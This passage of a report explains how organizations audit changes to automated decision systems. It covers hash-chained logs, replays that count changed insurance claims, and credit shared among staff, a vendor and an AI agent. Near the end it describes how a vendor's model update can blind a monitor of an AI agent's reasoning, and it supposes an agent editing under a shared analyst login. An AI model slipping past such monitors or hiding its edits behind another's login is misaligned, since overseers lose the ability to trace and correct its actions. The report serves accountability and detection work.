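The prototype does not show how the trail would work in a real organization. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate its use with two invented cases, the bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital assistant that drafts doctors' notes. They leave to later research the questions of how auditors would use such records and whether people behave differently when a trail exists. Nobody yet knows how often a busy manager would give a useful reason for an approval.

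### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a *hash chain*, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries. The prototype uses SHA-256, a standard method that produces 256-bit values.

A toy version with two-digit values starts from 1. For each entry, it multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the threshold in hundredths, and keeps the last two digits.

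| Entry | Threshold | Calculation | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 3 × 1 + 90 = 93 | 93 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3 × 93 + 85 = 364 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3 × 64 + 88 = 280 | 80 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to 0.89 to hide how low the threshold went. The calculation now gives 368, whose last two digits, 68, don't match the stored 64. If the person also replaces the 64, the calculation for entry 3 gives 292, and 92 doesn't match the stored 80. To hide the edit, the person has to recalculate every later value. In the toy version some alterations would go undetected by coincidence, but with SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

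Someone who controls the whole log can alter it and recalculate all the hashes, and the altered chain will pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorizes the actions of AI agents, notes that only a copy of the latest hash kept outside the log exposes such a rewrite. An auditor who had written down the original hash, 80, would notice that it was now 92.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the rest still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges that the check in its own software accepts a log that is empty or missing its latest entries. To detect such deletions by replaying the chain, an auditor also needs an outside record of the latest hash or the number of entries. Without that record, Ojewale and colleagues' statement that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the trail is too strong, but their design allows for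 one through an external timestamping service.

The protection takes very little computing time. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured tens of microseconds per event for a similar hash-chained log. At 50 microseconds each, the insurer's million claims would add less than a minute of computing a year. Nakrani's check also caught every alteration in 2,000 randomized trials, though Nakrani notes that this follows from how a hash chain works.

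### Changes that nobody entered

A hash chain protects only what someone has entered. If an administrator changes the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 directly in the live database and logs nothing, every hash will still match. The chain also preserves false reasons, such as "reduce review backlog" entered by a head of claims who actually lowered the threshold to earn a bonus for fast payments.

An auditor can detect the missing entry from a version stamp if the software calculates the stamp from the rule itself. The software could hash the rule together with its current threshold each time it handles a claim, and store the result with the claim. After the administrator's edit, claims would carry a hash that matches no change record. The auditor would know that someone had bypassed the procedure, though not who. A label that staff type in, such as "v14", would stay the same after the edit. The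 auditor can't use a hash to check the stated reason, and would have to compare it with other evidence, such as the actual length of the queue in March.

Logs can also lose entries without any bad intent. Open Policy Agent lets staff leave certain results out of the log, and it discards entries above a rate limit if staff have set one. An insurer that left out automatic payments to save space would lose the entries that show what the lower threshold did. A crash can also destroy entries that the software has not yet saved. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measures how well a log preserves a single decision from the moment the system confirms it until recovery after a failure.

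The log described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) also records which policy was behind each decision, so anyone who recovers an entry could still trace it to a rule.

### Signed pointers between vendor and customer

If a vendor runs the model, part of the chain is in the vendor's log, which the insurer usually can't read. Ojewale and colleagues propose *signed pointers* for such cases. The vendor publishes the address of its log, the identifier of one event in it and a few details that are safe to disclose, such as the model's version and a hash of the model file. It signs the pointer with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

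The insurer could store such a pointer when its vendor switches models on March 12. If letters about missing amounts started that day, an auditor could confirm that the vendor had recorded a change and which version it had installed, without learning how the vendor trained the model. In a serious dispute, a court or regulator could ask for the full entry and check that it matched the pointer.

Signed pointers are in the design but not in the prototype. They also depend on the vendor to publish them, keep the log and open it when necessary. Cobbe, Lee and Singh recommend in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organizations have ways to audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information. An insurer has the most power to negotiate a clause that allows this before it signs the contract.

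### Records from before the first case

Cobbe, Lee and Singh divide a system's life into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and want records from each stage. For commissioning, which includes defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying the product, they suggest keeping documents such as board minutes and consultants' reports. At the insurer, the minutes might show that the board had rejected hiring more handlers before anyone proposed 0.85.

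Their approach comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision, not whether it was right. Because of this focus on process, they want records of what people actually did, which often differs from the written procedure. They call it "unwitting opacity" when the people responsible don't think to record something relevant. An edit that staff file as routine maintenance fits that description.

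The Commonwealth Ombudsman is more concerned with legal authority. Its guide recommends linking each rule to the section of law it applies, which might have exposed Colorado's unauthorized limits for cancer patients. The checklist covers whether the audit trail is protected from tampering and whether it shows who changed what and when, who made the final decision, and how change control affected the system.

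The checklist is not mandatory. The modification history it describes leaves out the reason for an edit, which Ojewale and colleagues' approvals include. An agency could reasonably combine the two, recording the law behind each rule and the reason for each choice the law left open.

### Tracing what an agent relied on

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it acts, so knowing its version and prompt may not explain a particular action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that cancels a reservation. An auditor might ask which policy governed the cancellation, or where the agent got the reservation number. The policy is in the airline's instructions and the number is in the customer's message, so naming a single cause of the action would be misleading.

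They built a test of 1,396 such questions and a system to answer them. Three small models rank the earlier steps by how relevant each seems to the part of the action in question. If all three put the same step first, the system chooses it; otherwise, a language model picks from their top candidates. The system found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model tested.

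An investigator could use this method to decide where to look first, but its answers are wrong more than a third of the time, so they are weak evidence against a named person. The method also traces only the visible history, not the model's internal computation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of similar work, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of evidence, and no reviewed system whose description showed that its traces were tamper-evident.

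### Where the chain breaks

Even with a perfect stamp, a claim's outcome can be hard to attribute to a particular change if several components changed together. Suppose the vendor switched models on March 12 and the insurer added its sentence about undated estimates the same night. The next day, a customer whose undated estimate reads "approx. €900" gets a letter. The stamp identifies both new versions, and either could have caused the letter.

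The insurer could run the estimate through the old model with the new prompt, and through the new model with the old prompt. If only one of these combinations produces a letter, the change in that combination is fairly clearly the cause. If neither does, the two changes mattered only together, as ICE's scoring edits of January 2014 did. The test requires the old model, which the vendor may have retired.

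A shared login such as "claims-service" makes the actor field useless too. Signing the entries would prove only that someone or something with access to that account made them.

One approval often covers several changes. The insurer might release 60 edits together as "release 42", with a single approval from the head of engineering. The chain from the false claim would then end at someone who may never have noticed the threshold. Ojewale and colleagues' approvals have a scope, but "release 42" would be a valid one. A separate approval for each edit that can change a case's outcome would solve this, provided someone identifies those edits beforehand.

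If a vendor doesn't identify the model version, the customer can't determine which version decided a case. Regular tests could show the insurer roughly when the model's behavior changed, but not who changed it or why.

### What the records cost

The stamp itself takes almost no space. A 40-character commit hash on each of the insurer's million claims adds up to 40 megabytes a year. Even for the 3.8 billion moderation decisions in the European Commission's database, the hashes would take about 152 gigabytes.

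Storing everything needed to repeat a decision costs much more than storing the stamp, especially when the inputs include photographs or long documents. Cobbe, Lee and Singh warn that recording everything is often impractical and can overwhelm reviewers. They recommend choosing records according to who will need them. The stamp is too small for its size to justify leaving it out, but there may be good reasons not to keep every input forever.

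Privacy is a more serious objection, because a decision log can hold people's incomes, illnesses and addresses. Open Policy Agent can remove sensitive fields before it uploads an entry, and it lists the ones it removed. But if the insurer removes the facts that produced a score, nobody can later use the entry to test a new version. Ojewale and colleagues also warn against using such logs to watch employees, which is a risk when every edit is recorded with the name of the person who made it.

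Deleting old entries creates a conflict with the hash chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*

An organization that deletes log entries can keep cryptographic proofs for them or accept what a 2026 paper calls a "verifiability boundary", a point before which nobody can check whether the log is complete.

The system in *aiAuthZ* avoids much of this conflict. It erases the encrypted personal data in an old entry but keeps the entry's hash and outcome, so the chain can still be verified. The insurer could likewise erase a customer's details after some years and keep the record that the claim was paid under revision 7c1e90a. However, a hash can still reveal predictable data. A century has only about 36,500 birth dates, so someone could hash them all and find the one that matches.

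Trade secrets can keep people from seeing records that exist. Cobbe, Lee and Singh mention an Australian applicant who was refused information about how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. An insurer may not want fraudsters to know that 0.85 is enough, but it could still give a customer the version stamp, the date of the last change and the name of the body that approved it.

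## Counting the cases a change decided and crediting the change

An auditor can use the version stamp on the false claim of March 14 to find the edit that lowered the threshold and the people responsible for it, but the stamp doesn't show how many other claims the edit decided. The insurer could truthfully give that number as 1,000,000, 80,000 or about 4,000, depending on what it counts.

### Three ways to count

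*Handled cases* are all the cases that go through the new version. The software compares the score of each of the insurer's 1,000,000 yearly claims with 0.85, so the new threshold handles all of them. A database query on the version stamp would give this number, but the number exaggerates the effect of the edit, because a claim that scores 0.97 gets paid under either threshold.

*Changed cases* are those the new version treats differently from the old one, in this case the 80,000 claims that skip review. To count them, the insurer has to know what the old version would have done with each claim.

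*Changed outcomes* are cases that end differently for the customer. If handlers would have refused 5% of the 80,000 claims, the edit changed 4,000 outcomes. The software can't calculate that figure, because it depends on what people would have decided. The insurer could estimate it by sending a random 1,000 of the claims to handlers anyway. If the handlers refused 50, the estimate would be 4,000, with a margin of error of about 1,100.

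The insurer also has to define an outcome. If it counts only whether a claim gets paid, 4,000 outcomes changed, but all 80,000 customers may get their money weeks earlier. Hausman's study of the detention program measured changed outcomes by comparing actual releases before and after the edit.

### Running old cases again

The usual way to find changed cases is a *replay*, which runs the same past cases through the old and new versions. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a replay tool for rules about who may open which files and databases. When an administrator proposes a new rule, the tool retrieves the access attempts from the past 90 days, runs them through both the current and the proposed rules, and lists every attempt whose result differs.

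Running the current rules again is necessary even though the log contains the original results, because administrators may have made other edits during the 90 days. A comparison with the logged results would mix the effects of those edits with the effect of the new edit. For the same reason, if the insurer tests a new rule in April on claims from February, it should first run those claims at 0.85, the threshold now in force, even though the software originally used 0.90.

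Google Cloud lists some results as unknown, for example when the person running the test isn't allowed to see one of the rules. An insurer that had deleted some customers' photographs should likewise report the affected claims separately instead of counting them as unchanged. The tool also fails if there are more than 5,000 logged attempts, about as many claims as the insurer receives in two days. A replay covers only the chosen period, so 90 days of summer claims would provide little evidence about burst pipes.

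Lenders call a similar comparison a *swap-set analysis*. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) recommends it when a lender replaces an old scorecard with a new one. Swap-ins are applicants whom only the new scorecard accepts, and swap-outs are those whom only the old one accepts. If each scorecard accepts 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, there could still be 600 swap-ins and 600 swap-outs, so 1,200 cases would change while the approval rate stayed the same.

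The effect of those 1,200 decisions on the lender's losses is harder to determine. The lender knows whether past swap-outs repaid because it gave them loans under the old scorecard. It refused the swap-ins, so it can only estimate whether they would have repaid.

NAIC (2020), the association of American state insurance regulators, advises its members to obtain a replay when they review a pricing model, in which the insurer reprices its current policies under the new plan. The analysis should show how the increases and decreases are distributed, and how much of the largest changes comes from the model itself. NAIC separately advises regulators to find out whether the new model predicts losses better than the old one. A model that predicts losses better can still raise a particular customer's premium by 24%.

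### Accurate models that disagree

*Predictive churn* is the share of cases on which two successive models disagree. It is hard to infer from the models' accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that is right 90% of the time and a successor that is right 91% of the time. The two may disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%.

For yes-or-no decisions, churn equals *a* + *b* − 2*c*, where *a* and *b* are the two models' error rates and *c* is the share of cases that both get wrong. In the example, *a* is 10% and *b* is 9%. If the new model errs only on cases that the old one also got wrong, *c* is 9% and churn is 1%. If the models never err on the same case, *c* is zero and churn is 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that, in general, churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. For the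 insurer's million claims, a one-percentage-point improvement in accuracy could therefore mean between 10,000 and 190,000 changed decisions.

Retraining a model can produce churn even when nothing else changes. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that two models trained on the same data may disagree because training often involves chance. So the insurer's Sunday retraining could change which customers wait for a handler even in a week with no new claims to learn from. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that training copies of a network to learn from each other's predictions reduced the differences between retrained models by 35%.

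### How much language-model updates change

Several studies have measured what happens to individual cases when a newer language model replaces an older one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counted questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) asked each question ten times per model and counted only changes larger than random variation would explain. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had models score research proposals and compared the top 30% under each version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

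| Update | Overall change | Change in individual cases | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Accuracy down 0.6 points | 29.1% of correct answers lost | Sheng and Lu |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Accuracy up 1.6 points | 21.3% of questions reliably better or worse | Cacioli |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Accuracy up 2.8 points | 28.0% of questions reliably better or worse | Cacioli |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores slightly more lenient | 37% of the top 30% replaced | Zhang and Yang |
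| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Share of papers accepted down from 62% to 10% | 52% of papers moved from accept to reject, none the other way | Guo |

The percentages have different denominators, so ranking the updates by them would be wrong. In the first row, Llama 3 answered 951 of 3,000 questions correctly. Its successor got 277 of those wrong but must have gotten about 260 of the others right, which is why the average barely changed.

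The Llama and Qwen models in these tests were small, and the rates depend heavily on the task. On school-level math problems, the five updates Sheng and Lu tested lost between 2.6% and 23.6% of the correct answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models that grade search results, reports a loss of only 5.7% for one recent update of Google's Gemini. But Guo tested large commercial models and found a similar drop in acceptances between two Gemini versions, from 68% to 15%.

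An organization that uses a threshold can correct for some score changes by adjusting it, but not others. If a new model scores every claim 0.03 lower but ranks them in the same order, an insurer can lower its threshold by 0.03 and pay the same claims as before. If the model ranks the claims differently, no threshold will restore the old selection. Zhang and Yang found another problem in an update of Mistral's small model, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The new version still wrote a different justification for each proposal, so someone who read only a few might not have noticed the problem.

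### A threshold, a vendor update and a prompt

The numbers in this example are invented. The insurer's head of claims lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 (change T). In the same month, the vendor replaces the scoring model (change U). The insurer replays a year of claims under each combination of model and threshold and compares the results with those from the old model at the old threshold.

| Change | Moved to automatic payment | Moved to human review | Changed cases |
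|---|---|---|---|
| T alone | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| U alone | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| T and U together | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |

U alone leaves the payment rate unchanged, but 25,000 customers who would not have waited for a handler before now do. A manager who watched only the payment rate would conclude that the vendor's update had done nothing.

Together the two changes alter the outcome of 120,000 claims, not 130,000, because 5,000 claims move twice and end up where they started. One of these claims scored 0.92 under the old model and 0.87 under the new one. The update alone would send it to a handler, but with the lower threshold the software pays it automatically, as it did before.

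The insurer now has to divide 120,000 changed cases between two changes that, introduced separately, would account for a total of 130,000. If it introduces T first, T accounts for 80,000 and U adds 40,000. If it introduces U first, U accounts for 50,000 and T adds 70,000. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders.

| Order | Added by T | Added by U |
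|---|---|---|
| T first | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| U first | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Average | 75,000 | 45,000 |

The two credits add up to 120,000, and a change that affected no claims in any combination would get no credit. The insurer could instead assign credit by the order in which the changes went live. That seems fair if the head of claims studied the old model's scores before choosing 0.85, but the credit then depends on whether the vendor's update arrived on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

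Guo used much the same averaging on real models. Two versions of Claude Opus had each written critiques of papers and then given ratings, so Guo had each version rate both its own critiques and the other's. On 79 papers, the accept share fell by 51 points from the older version to the newer one. The newer version's harsher critiques lowered it by 35 points, and a change in how each version's final verdict compared with its rating of its own critique lowered it by another 30. The newer version offset 14 points of the drop by rating the same critiques more generously.

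An average can hide a large difference. When the models could also see the paper, the newer critiques lowered the accept share by 50 points if the older version did the rating, but by only 23 if the newer one did. The average of 36 describes neither case well, so it would be better to publish the separate results along with it.

The number of replays also doubles with each added change. Two changes need four replays, including the starting point, and ten need 1,024. The 60 edits in "release 42" would need more than a billion billion. The insurer would have to estimate the average from a random selection of orders, or first set aside the edits that can't affect a claim.

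### Who gets the credit

The third change, P, is the sentence telling a language model to treat undated repair estimates as missing. An AI agent wrote it and an employee approved it. It changes 20,000 cases, all in a queue that the scoring model never handles. The three changes together therefore account for 140,000 changed cases. The insurer wants to know what share of these people decided, and the answer depends on the rule it uses.

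| Rule | People at the insurer | Vendor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each change once | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Credit the author of each change | 53.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Credit the approver of each change | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Counting each change once requires no replay, but it assumes that all changes matter equally. It is also easy to manipulate. If the head of claims lowered the threshold in five monthly steps, people would have made five of the seven changes, or 71%, although the final threshold would be the same.

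Crediting authors with the cases their changes decided assumes that whoever wrote a change also chose it. That is reasonable for the threshold if the head of claims picked the number. It is less reasonable for the prompt if an employee told the agent exactly what to write. In that case, the agent's 14.3% should go to the employee.

Crediting approvers assumes that approval is a real decision, which is doubtful if the employee approved the sentence in a batch of 40 requests. The rule must also cover changes that nobody at the insurer approved. U was installed automatically, so the table credits it to the vendor. But someone at the insurer had accepted automatic updates, and crediting that person would raise people's share to 100%.

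The order of T and U matters less than the choice of whom to credit. With authors credited, people's share would be 57.1% if T came first and 50.0% if U did. Crediting P to the person who approved it instead of the agent that wrote it changes the share by 14.3 points. A more exact replay can't settle whether approval counts as deciding, so a published share should always come with the rule used to assign credit.

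The insurer also has to choose what to count. If it counts only the total number of automatic payments, T adds 80,000 and U adds none, and the vendor gets no credit for T and U. If it counts changed cases instead, a customer who starts waiting and one who stops waiting count equally and don't cancel out.

### Choosing a baseline

Every replay needs a version to compare with. Comparing with the previous version shows what an edit did, but comparing with the last reviewed version is better for catching a series of small edits. The insurer could also compare its software with having handlers review every claim. If the software now pays 680,000 claims a year automatically, all 680,000 would count as changed under that comparison, and most of the credit would go to whoever decided to automate payments.

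The loss rate between two model versions can depend on which one is the baseline. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgments Llama 3 got right, while switching back lost 21.8% of those Llama 3.1 got right. The number of cases on which the two models disagree is the same in both directions.

The baseline is hardest to choose for a setting that nobody has changed, such as the insurer's €2,000 limit, because there is no old version to replay cases against. The insurer could compare the current limit with one that had risen with repair prices, say €2,600, and find that 30,000 claims a year wait for a handler only because the limit did not rise. But it could also have picked €3,000 and found more. The figure is most meaningful if someone had proposed €2,600, because whoever rejected the proposal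 then had a specific alternative to consider.

### When people adapt

A replay of the software alone misses any change in how people behave under the new version. With 80,000 fewer claims to review, the insurer's handlers have more time for each of the 200,000 they still review. If the extra time leads them to refuse 11% of those claims instead of 10%, the new threshold has led to 2,000 more refusals among claims whose route through the software didn't change.

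Customers can adapt as well. Once people learn that claims with four clear photographs usually get paid at once, more of them will send four photographs, including people who invented the damage. Last year's data does not include these new claims. To account for such effects, the insurer could apply the new threshold in only some regions for a few months and compare the results with the other regions. This would measure the combined effect of the software, the handlers and the customers, but the insurer could no longer identify which individual claims the threshold had changed.

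### When cases have unequal stakes

The shares in the table give every case equal weight. Suppose the claims that T and U changed are worth €300 on average, and those in P's queue are worth €3,000. By value, T accounts for €22.5 million, U for €13.5 million and P for €60 million. The AI agent's share as an author rises from 14.3% to 62.5%.

Neither figure is more correct. Most of the money in P's queue may arrive only two weeks late, whereas some of the other customers might lose a payment altogether. Adding these effects together would require deciding how much each week of waiting should count. A record could instead list how many people got paid sooner, how many had to wait and how many got nothing, so that readers can weigh the effects themselves. Separate counts would also keep a few hundred wrongful refusals from looking negligible beside 80,000 faster payments.

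### Models that vary or disappear

If a language model has an even chance of treating "approx. €900" as a missing amount, two replays with the same version will disagree half the time. Cacioli found that comparing a single answer from each of the two Llama models missed 42% of the questions on which the models really differed, and that 25% of the differences it flagged were only noise.

The insurer can solve this by running each case several times under both versions. If the chance that a customer gets a letter rises from 20% to 70%, the insurer can count that as half a changed case and add up these fractions over all cases. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would give fairly reliable results. To save money, the insurer could use a random sample of a few thousand claims. It should also compare the old version with itself, as Guo did. When Guo repeated the reviews with an unchanged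 model, at most 5 of about 24 papers moved across the acceptance line, compared with 15 to 17 when the newer version replaced the older one.

A retired model can't be run again, but stored data can sometimes replace it. If the insurer kept the old scoring model's score for every claim, it can calculate what T alone would have done by comparing those scores with 0.85. It can also run the new model on the stored claims to fill in the rest of the table for T and U.

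This doesn't work for a prompt. If the vendor retires a language model on the day the insurer changes its instructions, the insurer can no longer separate the two effects. To separate them, it has to run the old model with the new instructions before the retirement date. A routine replay before every switch would ensure that it does.

### Finding changes that nobody recorded

So far the insurer knew which change it wanted to measure. If an administrator lowers the threshold directly in the live database, the insurer has to work backward from the outcomes to find the change. A *change-point test* searches a series of numbers for a date on which the pattern shifted. The software compares the numbers before and after each possible date and picks the date with the largest difference. It then checks whether a difference that large could easily arise by chance, allowing for the many dates it tried.

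The insurer receives about 2,740 claims a day. If it pays 60% of them automatically, chance would usually move the daily figure by less than two percentage points, so a jump to 68% would be obvious on the first day. The vendor's update would not show up in the daily figure, though testing groups of customers separately might reveal it.

Hausman needed to know the date of ICE's edit before measuring its effect. *Domestic abuse in the Covid-19 pandemic* points out that a change-point test does not need a date in advance, so researchers are less likely to find a shift only because they expected it on a certain day.

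*Process mining* uses more of the log, reconstructing the steps that cases go through and looking for differences over time. *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (2021) describes a program that keeps a window of recent cases as it moves through a log. When it finds a sequence of steps that does not occur in the window, it tests whether the process has changed or the case is just unusual. *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019) includes an example about traffic fines in Italy, where a stricter policy toward drivers slightly over the speed limit could explain a shift.

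Related methods look for changes in the decision rules. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) treats a change in a rule's conditions as one kind of "decision drift" that can appear in a log. If the insurer's log included each claim's score and result, the lowest score that led to automatic payment would be about 0.90 through March 8 and about 0.85 from March 9. An auditor could find the new threshold from the data without a change record.

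Hospitals have tested such methods on *clinical decision support* systems, which warn doctors about problems such as a dangerous dose. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarizes a comparison of six statistical methods, several of them change-point tests, on four of these systems. All six identified the malfunctions that researchers already knew about, which rule and data changes had caused. The result doesn't show how many other malfunctions the methods would miss or how often they would raise a false alarm.

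*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, who concluded that alert malfunctions were widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring did not catch them before they reached users. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists software releases and new hospital policies among the causes, so the person whose edit breaks an alert may never have worked on it.

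### Whether watching outcomes is enough

An organization might wonder why it should keep change records if outcome data can reveal a change that nobody recorded. Monitoring outcomes tracks what happens to patients and claimants, which is what they care about. It can also catch a vendor's silent update or an edit that someone deliberately hid, and it doesn't depend on a busy manager to fill in a form honestly. It is probably better than change records for noticing that something has gone wrong.

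Output data can date a change precisely but are much worse at showing who caused it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots rate political actions every day. Mistral's interface changed on September 27. The chatbot's average score for the actions was 3.20 before that date and 2.50 afterward, and its comments became almost three times as long. Mistral said in its release notes that it was moving users to a new interface, but it does not state which model now answers. Users could not tell whether a different model, new instructions or some other setting had lowered the scores.

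Essay scoring has the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity shifted in all five model updates it tested. Because the models ran on a vendor's platform, the study could not separate the effect of new weights from that of new serving software.

Outcomes can also shift without any edit, as ICE officers' decisions did before the 2016 election.

Monitoring also depends on change records. *Recursive Governance* (2026) discusses a monitor that compares an AI agent's reasoning with a baseline from earlier runs. A vendor's new model can make that baseline meaningless, but the organization's change control doesn't register the vendor's release as a change. The monitor may then raise false alarms or, worse, miss real problems. *Recursive Governance* proposes suspending the agent after such a release until staff have built a new baseline, which they can do only if someone tells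 them about the release.

An auditor who finds a jump in automatic payments on March 9 can start with the change records from around that date. The payment data alone could look the same whether the head of claims lowered the threshold, the vendor raised its scores, or an agent made the edit under an analyst's login.
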